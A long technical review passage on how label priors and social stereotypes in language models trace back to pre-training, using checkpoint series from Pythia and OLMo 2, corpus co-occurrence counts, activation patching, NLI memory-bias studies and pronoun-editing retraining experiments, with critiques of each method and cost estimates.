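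With about 77,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and which of two datasets the pairs came from made little difference. Models built on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. The experiments started from instruction-tuned models, but the base versions showed the same difference in their word probabilities, so this bias was observable before any tuning.

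*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) also varies the training algorithm, combining two models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. This design can show whether an apparent effect of the data depends on the algorithm.

The choice of measures also contributes to the disagreement. Steed and colleagues used one test before fine-tuning and a different one afterwards, which can make a connection look weaker than it is. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) notes that earlier studies of bias transfer looked at fine-tuned models, and finds a strong correlation when a model is adapted only by prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.97 for prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Prompting leaves every weight unchanged, which makes such high correlations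 less surprising. They show that a bias persists across prompts, but not that it would survive fine-tuning.

To apply cross-tuning to word overlap, a researcher could take two base models and fine-tune one copy of each on MNLI and another on a version resampled so that most pairs with overlapping words are not entailments. Testing the untuned models too would reveal any change that both datasets cause, and using ten or more seeds would make the averages more reliable. If a model had linked overlap to entailment in pre-training, it should need more resampled examples to learn the opposite link than MNLI examples to learn the usual one.

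## Following a bias through the checkpoints of one training run

Cross-tuning compares finished models that differ in architecture as well as in pre-training text. Checkpoints from a single training run share their architecture and starting weights, so any difference between two of them must come from the training in between. A series of checkpoints also shows when a bias appears. If a model favours a label before it has been trained on any labelled examples, those examples can't be the source of the bias.

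The date only narrows the search, because a model typically sees billions of tokens between two saved checkpoints.

### Models with a public training history

Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia family, ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the random starting weights, ten early steps, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained the five smallest models nine more times each. Every run had its own random seed for the starting weights and the batches of text.

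For OLMo 2, Ai2 also released checkpoints from mid-training and post-training, so a researcher can follow one model from random weights to a finished assistant. DataDecide, by Magnusson and colleagues, keeps the architecture and the amount of training fixed and varies the training text. It includes 25 models with one billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different data recipe.

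Released checkpoints are not always what their names suggest. Yahia and colleagues compared the weights of OLMo 2 1B at different stages, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The instruction-tuned model scored 0.995 against the last mid-training checkpoint but almost 0 against the released base model. The released base model seems to come from a different run, so using it in a before-and-after comparison means comparing unrelated weights. Three early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B performed like an untrained model, although the checkpoints around them did not.

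### When stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues ran two stereotype tests on more than 780 checkpoints. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. They used 2,106 items from the second test, StereoSet, which works in a similar way. A model's score is the share of pairs for which

log P(stereotyped sentence) / its length in bytes > log P(other sentence) / its length in bytes

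The table follows OLMo 2 1B through training. The last column measures language ability. It is roughly the typical probability that the model gives to the correct last word of a passage.

| OLMo 2 1B | CrowS-Pairs score | Probability of the right last word |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 46.1% | 0.00 |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pre-training) | 54.9% | 0.07 |
| Step 130,000 (6.8%) | 58.1% | 0.15 |
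| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 0.21 |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 0.18 |
| After instruction tuning | 59.1% | 0.18 |
| After preference training | 59.9% | 0.16 |
| After reinforcement learning | 59.7% | 0.16 |

They date the main rise to the first 6.82% of pre-training. Even before that point, by step 10,000, the score had moved about two thirds of the way from its starting value to its final value.

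The later changes are too small to interpret. In a separate run with closely spaced checkpoints, the score fell from 59.3% to 56.4% within 1,000 steps, a bigger change than any in the table after step 130,000. The later stages may still have affected the model, even though the scores in the table stayed roughly flat. *How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints from the same model family on writing how-to instructions, and the 1B model's score rose from 1.59 to 6.39 during mid-training.

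The first row of the table shows that the untrained model scored 20.7% on the pairs about religion, far from 50%, even though it had no stereotypes. The scoring rule is probably the reason. A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens for its length scores higher. By the end of pre-training, the religion score had risen to 43.2%. Someone who tested only the finished model would conclude that it slightly prefers the counter-stereotypes about religion, although its score had moved 22.5 points towards the stereotypes. The gender score rose only 7.8 points, to 64.7%. A study of label bias should therefore report the starting score too, although it is not an exact correction, because the effect of token counts may change as the model learns.

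### Does the bias follow the words in the corpus?

Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes in the same way as the rest of the language, from which words occur together. To test this, they counted words in samples of the pre-training text. For a group word *u*, such as "Italy", and a descriptive word *v*, such as "lazy", they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ (times v occurs within 40 words of u + 1) × total words / ((count of u + 1) × (count of v + 1)) ]

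They then subtracted the PMI for the counter-stereotype from the PMI for the stereotype. Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" 300 times and "diligent" 30 times, but "lazy" is five times as common as "diligent" overall. The difference is log₂(10) − log₂(5) = 1, which means the ratio of "lazy" to "diligent" is twice as high near "Italy" as it is overall.

At each checkpoint, they computed the rank correlation between these differences and the model's preferences across all the pairs, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation at the start. From step 2,000 onwards it was reliably positive on both tests, in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and it stayed fairly stable through OLMo's later training.

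The corpus correlation is better evidence than the strong correlation between bias and language ability across checkpoints (0.90 for CrowS-Pairs), since almost any two quantities that rise early in training would correlate that way. The corpus correlation compares sentence pairs within one checkpoint, so a shared upward trend can't produce it. But the cause could still be something else in the text that accompanies co-occurrence, such as explicit statements of the stereotype.

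### The same model with another seed

Yahia and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differ only in their seed. All ten CrowS-Pairs scores rose steeply early in training and then changed little. The final scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, a spread of 3.94 points. For the pairs about physical appearance, the spread was 19.44 points, and the researchers conclude that an overall score can hide larger differences within one type of bias.

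The small number of test pairs could explain most of that spread. Only 72 pairs are about physical appearance, so 19.44 points amounts to 14 pairs. If ten models had identical tendencies and settled each pair by a weighted coin toss, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points on 72 pairs and 1.2 points on all 1,677. The observed values are 5.9 and 1.2. Real models with the same tendencies would agree on many pairs, so their scores would vary less than in the coin-toss case, and some of the observed spread could reflect true differences between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues also suspect that the variation they found in gender bias reflects unreliable tests more than real differences.

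Two faulty runs widen the overall spread as well. Van der Wal and colleagues identified seeds 3 and 4 as outliers whose training error jumped suddenly. These seeds have the two lowest CrowS-Pairs scores, and without them the spread falls from 3.94 points to 2.0.

Models with similar totals can still give different answers. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. One run is therefore enough to find roughly when a bias appears, but a claim about particular inputs needs several runs.

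### The same model with other text

These are some of the results for the 25 DataDecide models:

| Pre-training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without FLAN | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| DCLM web text | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM, only the 3% a classifier rated most educational | 52.0% | 60.0% |

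Each score is uncertain by a little over two points in either direction, so removing FLAN or Reddit made no detectable difference to the totals. Yahia and colleagues point to opposite movements within types of bias, such as the race score, which moved in different directions on the two tests when Reddit was removed. Each recipe was trained with only one seed, so such movements could easily be chance.

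The strict educational filter is an exception. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by seven points, far more than chance would explain, though the StereoSet score fell by only two. Other filters had inconsistent effects. Keeping the top 10% of documents by another quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for DCLM.

The FLAN result has little bearing on label bias, because neither stereotype test would detect a preference for "yes" or "entailment". FLAN could well teach a model that preference, but there is no particular reason why it should teach a model that old people can't learn.

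### Moving activations between the base model and the finished one

A flat score could hide a change in how the model produces its preference. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change with *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another and sees what happens to the output. They measured the preference as the average difference in log-probability per token:

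LPD = average over pairs of [ log P(stereotyped sentence) − log P(other sentence) ]

The procedure has three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes both sentences normally, and the researcher records its activations at every token and layer.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the researcher adds random noise to the input for the group word, such as "Italy". The model can no longer tell properly which group the sentence is about, and the preference shrinks.
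3. In the *patched run*, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but restores the clean activation at one token and one layer.

The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the lost preference that the restored activation brings back:

NIE = (LPD patched − LPD corrupted) / (LPD clean − LPD corrupted)

For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the clean LPD was 0.241, and noise lowered it to 0.145. Restoring the group word's activation in the first layer raised it to about 0.212, an NIE of 0.70.

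So noise on the group word removed only 40% of the preference. Some of the rest may come from information that survived the noise. But some is probably a preference for the stereotyped wording regardless of which group the sentence is about, much like a label prior. The published scores combine this preference with the one that does depend on the group.

Yahia and colleagues restored corrupted runs of post-trained models with activations from their base models, and vice versa, using small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. At the group word in the first layer, the borrowed activations worked about as well as the model's own. The NIE differed by at most 0.024, and no difference was statistically significant. So each model can use the other's internal representation of the group word. Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the representations of bias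 that pre-training created.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test is easy to pass. The first layer holds little more than the identity of the word, which post-training is unlikely to change. The weights of the two models were also nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.987 for Llama and 0.9999 for Qwen. Activations are usually interchangeable between networks this similar, even if the networks give different answers. He et al., for instance, shifted RoBERTa's label prior by adjusting about 0.1% of its parameters. A useful control would be to run the same patching test on a behaviour that post-training is known to have changed, such as following a user's misleading hint. If the activations were just as interchangeable there, the result for stereotypes would be weak evidence for the conclusion.

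### A shift in the overall rate and a stable pattern

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a large change after pre-training. They prompted four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B to write short life stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompts did not state the person's gender. Another model classified the person in each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or unstated. On stories with a known gender, the classifier was right 90.5% of the time.

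They fitted a logistic regression, leaving out the stories with no clear gender:

log-odds of a female character = constant + effect of the training stage + effect of the occupation + effects of education and sampling temperature

The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The occupational stereotypes persisted. The odds for nurses were 7.40 times those for artists, and the odds for carpenters were 0.006 times those for artists.

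Both findings can be true because the effects add up on the log-odds scale, so a new stage multiplies the odds for every occupation by the same factor. Suppose the base model makes half of its artists women:

| Occupation | Female characters, base model | Female characters, odds 3.14 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88% | 96% |
| Artist | 50% | 76% |
| Engineer | 19% | 42% |
| Carpenter | 0.6% | 1.8% |

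Every share rises, but their order stays the same, and the odds for a nurse remain over 1,200 times those for a carpenter. In label-bias terms, post-training moved the prior between "male" and "female", but the occupation still caused the same shifts.

However, the regression assumes this constant pattern and can't test it, because it has no term for a stage that affects some occupations more than others. The evidence for persistence comes from the separate rates for each occupation, which show that male-dominated jobs stayed the least likely to get a female character.

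A more serious problem is that Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the opening of a story to continue but gave the other three versions an instruction. The largest change, the factor of 2.31, therefore coincides with a change of wording, which can shift a preference by itself. The three later versions shared one prompt, and the differences between them are small compared with their margins of error. Running the continuation prompt on all four versions would separate the effect of training from the effect of wording.

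The instruction data do not explain the shift either. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were of men. These counts would have predicted a much smaller change, or one in the opposite direction.

These results are consistent with the flat stereotype scores. CrowS-Pairs tests how a model ranks two given sentences, and that ranking can stay the same while the model writes about women more often. A study that measures only the ranking or only the generated text can miss a change in the other.

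### What checkpoints reveal about labels

Yahia and colleagues relied on sentence comparisons, which involve no task labels, because early checkpoints often cannot produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even after five worked examples. They did run one multiple-choice test, BBQ, which has 58,492 questions with three lettered options each. The results amount to a small study of a label prior across checkpoints.

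The right answer in BBQ is A, B or C about equally often, but OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly preferred particular letters during pre-training, and the preference persisted after post-training. The 13B model had a similar preference early in pre-training, but its answers became more balanced later. Letter preferences can therefore arise in the first stage of training, before OLMo 2 is trained on FLAN. The five worked examples may have influenced which letter the models preferred, so the result does not show that ordinary text favours that letter.

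The letter preference also hid the stereotypes that BBQ was meant to measure. Its basic score is

score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1

A model that always answers "A" names the stereotyped person in about half of those cases, because the test spreads the answers evenly over the letters. Its score is then close to zero, whatever stereotypes it has.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found when a model learns to use the option letters at all. For example, they told an earlier OLMo 7B model that corn is yellow, then asked what colour corn is, with four colours as lettered options. Finished models answer such questions perfectly when they can reply with the word itself, so errors in the lettered version come from the format. The base model's accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to almost 100% between training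 steps 80,000 and 100,000.

Even then, the scores of the four letters were close together, and the gap between the right letter and the others kept growing as training continued. A preference for "A" of constant strength would therefore change many answers at step 100,000 but few at the end of training. To find when a label prior emerges, a researcher should track the log-odds of the labels as well as the answers.

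### Word overlap during pre-training

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) comes closest to a checkpoint study of word overlap. It reports the 530-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HANS at several points in pre-training. The model answered prompts with "True" or "False", without fine-tuning. Accuracy rose with more pre-training, but the published curves do not separate the two labels, so they can't show when a bias appeared.

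Without worked examples, the model strongly preferred one of the two answers. The paper attributes this to the content of the training data, but the wording of the prompt could also explain it. For one checkpoint, after 270 billion tokens, the paper gives separate results for each sentence type, with 32 worked examples in the prompt and a correction for the overall preference. Averaging them by group gives these values of discriminability (d') and criterion (c):

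| How the hypothesis relates to the premise | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged | 63.8% | 97.5% | 2.32 | 0.81 |
| An unbroken stretch of it | 84.0% | 60.9% | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| A complete grammatical part of it | 76.1% | 70.3% | 1.24 | −0.09 |

The model needed much less evidence to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeated a stretch of the premise word for word. This is a feature-triggered label bias that appeared without fine-tuning. It differs from BERT's bias because this model leaned towards "non-entailment" when the hypothesis only rearranged the premise's words. Copying may not be the only cause, since the groups of sentences also differ in grammar and some of the hardest sentences confuse people too.

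### The study that is still missing

A full study of label bias would run the same prompts at every checkpoint and score each label separately. OLMo 2 is a suitable model because its first training stage contains no FLAN data. Yahia and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters for lack of computing power, but *How2Everything* has already used checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B, so a larger study is feasible.

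The label prior is easier to track, since a content-free input does not require the model to understand the task. For lettered options, the researcher could estimate the prior for each letter by reordering the answers, as Zheng and colleagues do. The timing of a prior would hint at its cause. van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that models rely mainly on the frequency of single words early in training and turn to context later. A prior that comes from the frequency of the word "no" should therefore appear very early and might fade, while one that comes from the words that appear around it should appear later.

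For word overlap, the researcher would take pairs at several levels of overlap, as Rajaee and colleagues did for fine-tuned models, and record the average log-odds of "yes" at each level. An early checkpoint may give the same answer to every pair, so c can't be calculated, but its log-odds can still rise with overlap. In a model that can't yet do NLI, such a rise would still be informative, but a flat result would not.

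If a link between shared words and "yes" first appeared during OLMo 2's mid-training, it could come from FLAN or from the other new data. The two DataDecide models trained on Dolma 1.7 with and without FLAN offer a cleaner comparison, though Yahia and colleagues have so far compared them only on stereotypes. If only the model trained with FLAN shows the link, and the difference holds over several seeds, the bias came from FLAN's labelled examples.

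## Linking a bias to the text the model was pre-trained on

Comparing checkpoints can show when a bias appears, but not which of the billions of words the model was trained on in between produced it. To find out, researchers look for a property of the text that could explain the bias, such as how often a word occurs. Showing only that the text has this property is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the property predicts the model's behaviour, and strongest if training on an edited version of the text changes that behaviour.

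### Does the more common label word win?

The simplest possible explanation for the bias is how often the label words appear in the pre-training text. "No" is more common than "yes" in written English, which would fit the preference for "No" in *RBCorr*. But this one match is weak evidence, because with two labels an unrelated statistic would match the model's preference half the time by chance.

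*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* tests the idea on 20 pairs of label words. The prompts contained 4 to 30 worked examples, split evenly between the two labels. The five models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, often gave nearly every input the same label. With "circle" and "square" as labels and eight examples, all five answered "circle" every time, but all five worked well with "strong" and "weak". Ten of the pairs used the same film reviews, so only the label words could explain the differences between those ten.

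| Predictor of the label that the model overuses | Correct |
|---|---|
| The more common word, if at least 2.5 times as common | 7 of 14 |
| The model's preference without worked examples | 33 of 45 |
| The model's preference after a bare "Answer:" | 28 of 37 |

Frequency predicted 7 of 14 cases correctly, which is no better than chance. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 23% to 77%, and the cases are not independent because the models share word pairs. Frequency could still have a modest influence.

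The model's preference without examples is a better predictor, but worked examples can override it. Llama 3 preferred "wet" to "dry" without examples but overused "dry" with them. In a follow-up with four labels, the preference without examples predicted the overused label in only 144 of 435 cases (33%), compared with 25% expected by chance.

The paper concludes that the label prior is internal to the model and not an effect of corpus frequency. That does not rule out pre-training as the source, because a model learns which words follow a particular context as well as how common they are overall. For the prompt "Answer:", the two are related as follows:

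log [ P(w₁ after "Answer:") / P(w₂ after "Answer:") ] = log [ count of w₁ / count of w₂ ] + log [ share of w₁'s occurrences that follow "Answer:" / the same share for w₂ ]

Suppose "no" is four times as common as "yes", but only 1 in 10,000 occurrences of "no" comes right after "Answer:", compared with 8 in 10,000 for "yes". Then "yes" follows "Answer:" twice as often as "no" does, and a model that had learned the text perfectly would give "yes" the higher probability there. These figures are invented, but many occurrences of "no" are in phrases such as "no longer" and "no one", which have little to do with how people answer questions.

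A researcher could count how often each word follows "Answer:" in an open corpus such as Dolma and check whether these counts predict the model's preferences better than raw frequency does. The label collapse paper leaves open which properties of the training text make a pair of labels fail.

### Where a network stores word frequency

Language models store raw word frequencies, and one natural place for them is the output layer. In BERT, for example, this layer adds a fixed number to each word's score regardless of the input, so a higher number can make a common word more likely everywhere. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) finds that this final part of the network handles word frequency.

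*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that as a model's predictions become less confident, they move closer to the overall frequencies of words in text. It also identifies individual neurons, called token frequency neurons, that help control how close the predictions are to those frequencies.

A content-free input gives the model little information, so it should make the influence of word frequency easier to see. But predictions can move closer to the overall frequencies across tens of thousands of words and still rank a particular rare word above a more common one. For three word pairs that the label collapse study added later, the bare "Answer:" prompt favoured the rarer word in 7 of 9 cases.

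That study also examined where in the network the preference appears, by applying the output layer to the internal state after each earlier layer. In Llama 3 and iLLaDA, the difference between the two label words stayed near zero through the middle layers and appeared only in the last few. In LLaDA, some pairs of label words already differed at the input. A late difference is consistent with a preference stored near the output, but it does not show whether word frequency caused the preference.

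### Remembered statements in NLI

Pre-training text could also explain a bias that depends on the input. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two possible triggers for the answer "entailment": a hypothesis that the model has memorized as a fact, and a premise whose verb phrase is rarer than the hypothesis's.

The second trigger reflects a real pattern in language. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and entailment often goes from the specific to the general. For example, "sprint" entails "run" but not vice versa. A model could therefore often predict the direction of an entailment from word frequency alone.

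McKenna and colleagues used 1,784 sentence pairs, half of them entailments. Both sentences in a pair mention the same two people, places or things, so the verb phrases determine the label. In the *random-premise test*, the researchers replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that fits the same kinds of things and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The change usually makes "entailment" the wrong answer, though a manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were accidental entailments and another 3.8% were unclear.

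The researchers also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" on 41.3% of the random-premise pairs whose hypothesis it had called true, and on 18.8% of the other random-premise pairs.

To test the effect of frequency, they replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X" so that the models could not recall facts about them. They estimated how common each verb phrase was from Google's word counts for 1950 to 2019. They then excluded the one-third of pairs whose phrases were most similar in frequency.

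| | LLaMA 65B (base) | PaLM 540B (base) | GPT-3.5 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in false "entailment" answers when the model calls the hypothesis true | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Rise when the premise's verb phrase is the rarer one | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| Score on original pairs where memory suggests the right label | 65.5 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| Score where memory suggests the wrong label | 8.1 | 31.5 | 10.8 |
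| Score where frequency suggests the right label | 42.1 | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| Score where frequency suggests the wrong label | 32.3 | 53.0 | 43.2 |

The scores measure how well a model separates the two labels, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When relying on memory would give the wrong label, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 scored little better than chance. Frequency had a much smaller effect.

Changing the names also showed the role of memory. If "India exports tons of rice" becomes "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" and the hypothesis changes to match, the right label stays the same. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with their original names, but 66.5% with random rare names and 55.3% with random common ones.

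Half of the pairs are entailments, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from the published figures. They are 55.6% for the original pairs and 25.1% for the common names. The criterion c therefore rose from −0.78 to 0.27, which means GPT-3.5 went from answering "entailment" too readily to answering it too rarely. Its discriminability d' fell from 1.28 to 0.80.

McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more a model has read about a name, the worse it reasons about new statements that contain it. The same memory bias in reverse could instead explain their result. The model may have read enough about Helsinki to doubt that the city exports apples, which would make it less likely to answer "entailment".

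### What the NLI result says about origin

The strongest argument that the two biases come from pre-training is that they appear in LLaMA and PaLM, which had no post-training, so neither bias requires instruction tuning. The memory bias also depends on facts about the world, which a model learns mostly from ordinary text.

McKenna and colleagues did not examine the models' training text. They counted a hypothesis as remembered if the model labeled it true, which would also include plausible statements that were not in its training text. They repeated the analysis with a majority vote of the three models and found similar gaps. The vote reduces the influence of any one model, but all three could still label the same unseen statement true because it is plausible. Similarly, the word counts came from Google, not from the models' training corpora.

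The prompts also contained four worked examples with explanations, because LLaMA and PaLM performed close to chance without them. Every pair in a test had the same examples, so the examples alone cannot explain why the models treated remembered hypotheses differently. Belief bias is similar to the memory bias in NLI, yet *Instructed to Bias* found almost none in base models. The examples may explain this apparent conflict, because base models may not do the task well enough to show the bias without them.

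McKenna and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5's base model, so the role of instruction tuning in its bias remains unknown. GPT-3.5 showed the largest memory effect of the three models, but it also differed from LLaMA and PaLM in size, design and training text. Post-training evidently did not remove the bias. An instruction to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the two false "entailment" rates only slightly, from 41.3% to 39.0% and from 18.8% to 17.6%.

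In a smaller test without worked examples, GPT-4 also did worse on pairs where memory or frequency suggested the wrong label. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from newer models. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models were given descriptions that fitted two scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, the fact that the person did not formulate special relativity excludes Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. In one version of the test, with 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

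Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are frequent in pre-training text. Their mathematical argument assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Their test shows that familiar associations can still override the evidence in a prompt, but it does not replicate the NLI result because it has no entailment labels.

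### Counting in the actual training text

When a model's pre-training corpus is open, researchers can count words in it directly instead of using a stand-in such as Google's word counts. Yahia and colleagues did this for stereotypes and found that the model's preferences followed word co-occurrence in the corpus. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared gender in Dolma with gender in text generated by OLMo 7B, which Ai2 trained on Dolma.

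One study took up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words, such as "she" and "father", in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

They then had the base model and two post-trained versions write more than three million texts about people in these occupations, from prompts that did not state a gender. They counted a text as male or female only if all its gendered words were of one gender, and discarded the rest.

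| | Dolma | OLMo 7B, base | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of women's share from one half | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Average change in women's share from Dolma | | −8.5 points | +10.5 points | +27.1 points |

The base model's share of women in each occupation correlated strongly with the share in Dolma, the text it was pre-trained on. After post-training, the correlation was moderate to low. The distance from one half may not show such a change, because it is the same whether the skew is towards men or women. Dolma and the final model both score 0.25, but Dolma is skewed towards men and the final model towards women.

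Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the imbalance in its training text. Their counting method, which excludes texts with both female and male words, may account for part of this. Suppose 30% of gendered words are female and each text contains two such words, chosen independently. Then 9% of the texts contain only female words and 49% only male ones. Female texts therefore make up 16% of those counted, even though the model has amplified nothing. In real texts, both words often refer to the same person, so the effect would be smaller.

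The increase in women's share after post-training may also be due to a difference in prompts. The base model had to continue sentences such as "The nurse works", while the tuned versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a nurse". Gadhia and colleagues' comparison of OLMo 3 versions had the same weakness. The instruction data do not readily explain the increase, since 61% of the gendered associations in them were male.

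Dolma's occupational pattern partly persisted in the final model. Women's share rose by 52 percentage points for the life and social sciences but by only 10 for construction. Thaler and colleagues interpret the smaller rise as a persisting stereotype of "men's jobs". But the share would have risen by fewer points in occupations with very few women even if the odds had risen by the same factor everywhere.

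The strong correlation in the base model makes Dolma a likely source of the pattern, but it does not show that the counted words caused the pattern. Sentences with "she" and "nurse" tend to occur in documents with women's names, descriptions of hospitals and explicit statements about who becomes a nurse, and the model could have learned the pattern from any of these.

### Changing the pronouns and training again

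Researchers can test whether the pronouns themselves matter by changing them and leaving the rest of the text alone. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, did this with four Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this for the last 21%.

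Two tests measured the effect. The first was an adapted version of WinoBias, in which the model reads a sentence that mentions two occupations, such as one about a mover who asks a librarian how to find some books, and chooses "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotypical choices, and 0.5 means no bias. The second test was a revised version of the gender part of CrowS-Pairs.

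Training on the edited text lowered the stereotype scores on both tests at every model size. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models changed most, but they had started with more bias. The models' general language ability barely declined. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more because they learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns.

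This is causal evidence that pronouns in pre-training text affect gender bias, but it does not isolate the link between pronouns and occupations. The edit also made "her" much more common overall, and "him" and "her" are the label words in this version of WinoBias. If half of the stereotypical answers are "her", a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5, the same as an unbiased model, despite its extreme label prior. A general preference for "her" could therefore explain some of the improvement, but not the largest model's reversal on a balanced set, because always answering "her" cannot bring the score below 0.5.

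Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, avoided this problem by asking which of two occupations a pronoun refers to, so the possible answers are occupations. They worked with OLMo 2 1B and 7B early in pre-training and edited only documents that mention occupations for which the model showed a bias. In one run, they changed the pronouns to female ones for stereotypically male occupations, and in a separate run they did the reverse for stereotypically female occupations.

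Both edits reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences in both models. The 1B model changed more than the 7B model, but this does not contradict Biderman and colleagues' result, because the 1B model repeated 500 training steps and the 7B model only 150.

Nadkarni and colleagues also repeated the training on the unedited text. Results differed between runs even when the starting point, the text and its order were the same. They attribute this to the way training is divided among many processors. Because a single edited run could differ from the original model by chance alone, they ran each version three times.

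Their experiments on facts show that such an edit can leave much of the learning in place. To stop a model from learning, for example, that Paris is the capital of France, they replaced every document that mentioned both names during one stretch of training. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, so the names occurring together was one cause of the learning but not the only one. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents.

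### The same experiment on a task label

A label prior would be a good first target because it is easier to measure than a feature-triggered bias. Suppose a base model prefers "no" after a question, and the researcher suspects that question-and-answer text is the source. To test this, the researcher needs a model whose developer has published the exact order of the training text and checkpoints that each contain enough information to resume training. Pythia and OLMo 2 both qualify.

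The researcher would search a stretch of the text for "yes" and "no" directly after a question, then train three versions from the same checkpoint:

- One version repeats the original text.
- Another has "no" changed to "yes" in enough of the answers to reverse their balance.
- A control has the same number of "no"s removed from other places, such as "no longer", with the sentences reworded to keep them natural.

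The researcher should measure the preference with both plain and reversed questions. If the changed answers shift the preference but the control does not, the preference comes from the context in which the words appear. If the control shifts it equally, the words' overall frequency is the better explanation.

A word-overlap bias would be harder to link to the pre-training text. One possible source, though this is a guess, is dialogue in which "yes" introduces a repetition of the question, as in "Did the actor pay the judge? Yes, the actor paid the judge." The edit could shorten such answers to "Yes, he did", which keeps the number of "yes" answers the same but removes most of the shared words. The model would also have to be capable enough for the overlap test to be meaningful.

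Biderman and colleagues' figures for the full training of each Pythia model allow a cost estimate. The last column assumes five runs of each of the three versions:

| Pythia model | Full training, GPU-hours | Last 7%, one run | Last 7%, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 2,540 | 178 | 2,667 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 7,120 | 498 | 7,476 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 33,500 | 2,345 | 35,175 |

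At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 15 runs would cost about $15,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and $70,000 for the largest of the three. Searching and editing 21 billion tokens would add to the cost.

Repeating only the last 7% of training would show whether such text can change the preference, but not whether it created the preference. To test that, the researcher would have to edit the text from the start and train each version in full. Fifteen full runs of the 1.4-billion-parameter model would take 106,800 GPU-hours, or about $214,000.
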